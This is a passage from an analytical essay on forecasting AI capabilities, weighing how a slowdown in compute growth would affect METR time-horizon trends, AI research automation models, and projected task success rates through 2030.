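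To test the first equation, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods are nearly constant. They estimated ε at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. A single slope fitted all the models reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

Horizons levelled off for the models with the most compute. Whitfill and colleagues note that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so extra compute in that family meant only extra parameters. When they adjusted for this imbalance, the fit improved from an R² of 0.906 to 0.949, although some levelling off remained. This suggests that compute lengthens the horizon less when it goes only to extra parameters than when the developer divides it well between parameters and text. The evidence is thin, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred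 most of the horizons from other benchmarks and METR measured the Llama models less carefully than usual.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the equation to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moves the projected arrival of a month-long horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and delays it by seven years at 80% success. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling off suggests they might, the delay for even the week-long horizon grows from two years to seven.

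GPT-6 Astra has already reached roughly that week-long horizon. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025, models would have reached it in early 2028. The early arrival casts doubt on a fixed ratio between compute growth and horizon growth. If the two were strictly proportional, compute growth would have had to roughly double for the horizon's doubling time to fall from seven months to 3.6. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that something else contributed. The early arrival doesn't show how a compute slowdown would affect horizons, because the projected slowdown hadn't begun.

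### How much would a slowdown matter?

A simple formula covers the range of views. Let s be the share of horizon growth that scales with compute growth, and r the fraction of compute growth that remains after a slowdown. Then

new doubling time = old doubling time / (1 − s × (1 − r))

The table starts from a 3.6-month doubling time and a 40-hour horizon, with compute growth halving immediately (r = 0.5). A work month is 167 hours and a work year is 2,000 hours.

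| Share that scales with compute growth | Doubling time | Horizon growth per year | Wait for a work-month horizon | Wait for a work-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 7 months | 20 months |
| 25% | 4.1 months | 7.6-fold | 8 months | 23 months |
| 50% | 4.8 months | 5.7-fold | 10 months | 27 months |
| 75% | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold | 12 months | 33 months |
| 100% | 7.2 months | 3.2-fold | 15 months | 41 months |

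The 50% row shows the case where half of the progress comes directly from compute and the other half comes from better methods, which keep improving at the same rate. In the 100% row, methods also improve more slowly, for example because researchers can run fewer experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI in which λ/β is about 0.95, so the direct share of training compute is 1/1.95, or 51%. The gap between 4.8 and 7.2 months therefore comes almost entirely from different assumptions about whether better methods need ever more experiment compute. The direct share is also uncertain, and estimates for exam-style tests range from about 25% of recent gains to more than 100%.

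The disagreement hardly matters for the next year. In projections starting from September 2026, the horizon reaches a work-month before the end of 2027 even in the slowest row, but the dates for a work-year horizon range from mid-2028 to early 2030.

Kwa and colleagues observed in 2025 that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was eight doublings short of a month-long horizon. At their doubling time of 218 days, models would reach that horizon in 4.8 years, in autumn 2029. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it in 2.4 years, in spring 2027. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, either date would be only one doubling later.

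All these waiting times assume that doublings continue at a steady rate beyond 40 hours. Nobody yet knows how much harder tasks become for AI at those lengths, so the calculated dates are less certain than they look.

### Models in which AI does some of the research

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes the feedback loop that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. It has eight parameters, and its two main equations are:

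growth of S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln(H)))

S is the efficiency of methods, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, σ is the logistic function, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Humans do only the tasks that AI can't, so each remaining task gets twice as many people when AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as many when it does 99%.

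The model assumes that methods were becoming five times more efficient per year as of January 2026, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Effective compute therefore starts out growing 13-fold a year. On a log scale, 37% of that growth comes directly from compute. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032, even though compute growth slows.

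METR found that changing the relative weights of labour and compute in research barely affected this date, because both inputs grow quickly. This is consistent with the table above, since the test changed only the weights. It kept the compute path the same, so it doesn't show what would happen if compute grew more slowly than assumed.

METR left time horizons out of the model because it considers the larger, 33-parameter AI Futures Model too sensitive to them. Changing one assumption, about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move that model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

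The AI Futures Project has since reduced this dependence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One is AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, is how much AI already speeds up programmers. In its simplest form:

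speed-up after t months = 1 + (current speed-up − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time d of 5 months, and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it takes 15 months. Compute doesn't appear in this equation, but in the full model a slowdown in compute also slows the growth of the speed-up.

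The three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement supports those dates less than it seems to, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) greatly shortened their forecasts in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. All of them now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given that milestone a 50% chance before 2029. The new evidence was about AI assistance and included almost nothing about model size.

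### Is compute growth already slowing?

Growth in new AI computing capacity has slowed from its 2023 peak, but by much less than half. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

That figure is for new chips, not the total in use. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total must fall towards that rate. The logarithmic growth rate would then be 23% lower (r = 0.77). A 3.6-month doubling time would become 4.1 months if half of progress scales with compute growth, and 4.7 months if all of it does.

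Some of this may already have happened. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year. Yet METR's latest figures show no sign that horizons are growing more slowly, which counts against a quick, proportional link between the world's compute and the best models' horizons.

It counts less against a link within each company, because a leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 came to almost $10 billion. These figures measure dollars rather than operations, and they include the cost of serving customers. A company also can't grow faster than the world's supply forever. If its compute grows fourfold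 a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, its share rises 1.6-fold a year, and a company that starts with a tenth of the total would have all of it within five years.

### Success rates in 2030

Mertens and colleagues also extrapolate from release dates, but they forecast success rates instead of task lengths. Using the frontier models in their survey, they fit

log-odds of success = α + δ × release date + β × log₁₀(duration)

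and extend the line. If the trend continues, AI will complete most of the survey's text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard with 88–97% success by 2030, depending on the length of the task. For work as good as an average worker's the range is 85–96%, and for superior work it is 78–91%.

The same equation implies that feasible task length doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. But success rates in the survey rose by only about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The doubling time is short largely because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success rates corresponds to a large increase in feasible task length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to forecast success rates.

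The effect of a compute slowdown also looks much smaller on this measure. On tasks of about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of about 0.35 in log-odds per year. At that rate, success would reach about 92% at the start of 2030. It would reach 88% if progress were a quarter slower, as in the 50% row of the table, and 84% if progress were half as fast. An employer who has to check the work would still notice the difference, because 84% success means twice as many failures as 92%.

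Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because compute, chips and methods could all improve more slowly than before. Progress at Anthropic has sped up since the survey's newest model came out, so calling it an upper bound now seems overconfident. If the acceleration extends to ordinary office work, which nobody has shown, success rates could rise faster than projected.

The size finding does little to weaken this projection. It would matter if developers had improved their frontier models mostly by enlarging the networks and continued to do so, because the gains on long tasks would then fall behind. But in the survey, the frontier models improved by about the same amount at every task length.

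### Two predictions of a slowdown

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

horizon = ceiling × σ(a × release date + b)

Such a curve rises fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling. The fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling should be below twice that horizon, which is about 4.6 hours.

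Later models have passed this ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month as the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on METR's first suite. Time Horizon 1.1 gives longer horizons, about 1.6 times as long for GPT-5, but raising the ceiling by that factor brings it to only about 7 hours. The lower end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours.

Their second model treats progress as the product of two technologies:

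horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base model's abilities and its reasoning follow separate S-curves. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's original trend until July 2026, then levels off.

On METR's seven-month trend, horizons would have been about six hours in July 2026. Reasoning would have been only halfway to its ceiling by then, so the final plateau should be roughly 12 hours, or somewhat more if the base model was still improving. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is well above that. The estimates come from different tasks, but that difference would have to lengthen horizons more than threefold for the forecast to hold.

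Ge and colleagues said they were offering a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and acknowledged that the fits weren't strictly comparable. Their S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared error in minutes depends mostly on the last few models, which happened to lie on a fairly straight line.

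Their forecast failed, but their more general warning still holds. They prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look like exponential growth until the last one levels off. An exponential forecast therefore assumes that new sources of improvement will keep arriving. Reasoning was one such source and AI assistance with research may be the next, but a curve fitted to past horizons can't show whether another will follow.

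*METR Time Horizons* made the second prediction, that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The essay's best guess was that horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months, though progress might speed up instead if AI became useful enough in research.

The slowdown hasn't appeared in 2026. If horizons had doubled only every seven months after Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 24 hours by September, not 40. That comparison is weak by itself because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain, but METR's November figure of 3.6 months also suggests that progress hasn't slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report similar evidence from a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, more than the earlier trend for reasoning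 models would have predicted.

The prediction could still come true in 2027. The gains from reinforcement learning may also be slowing already, and AI assistance may be hiding the slowdown. A doubling time fitted to many months of releases would be slow to show a change in the last few months.

### How have earlier forecasts done?

Several forecasters who follow AI closely brought their dates forward in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. The group shortened its median estimates of the horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Together with other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubled its probability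 of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. It also predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check.

The best-known fast forecast, the *AI 2027* scenario, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. They were grading a scenario they had helped write, but its predictions were specific enough to check.

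In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. They got the broad mechanism right, since METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic comes from about that stage. They also expected limits on compute to slow horizon growth somewhat, which hasn't visibly happened.

These errors are a reason to widen forecast ranges, but not to always choose the fastest forecast. Global chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023, so faster growth in the world's compute can't explain why some forecasts were too slow. Forecasters more likely underestimated how much developers would gain from new ways of using compute, especially reinforcement learning and reasoning, and those gains may not repeat.

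### Practical rules for forecasters

A larger model will probably do better on short tasks, but it may not improve as much on week-long ones. If the estimate from the Llama and Qwen families holds for current models, ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, equal to about five and a half months of growth at the recent rate. The gain is likely to be smaller if the developer added only parameters. If the model also uses new training methods, not all of its improvement can be attributed to size.

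The effect of a compute slowdown depends on which compute slows down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A lasting cut in the growth of all research compute differs because it also limits experiments. In that case, it makes sense to calculate the forecast with several values of s, including 100%, and report the range. The effect would take some months to show, since developers have to finish experiments and training runs before they can release a model.

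A cheap new model that matches an older, expensive one shows that a given level of performance now costs less. It doesn't show that the next advance will need less compute, because the developer may have distilled the cheap model from a much larger one. Establishing that the two models are equal on long work requires comparing them on long tasks with the same inference budget.

Cheap models matter more for forecasts of how much work AI will do than for forecasts of how long a task it can handle. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, and Li estimates that its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year. A company with access to that capacity can put many more agents on tasks they can already do, including parts of AI research, even if the longest task they can handle stays the same.
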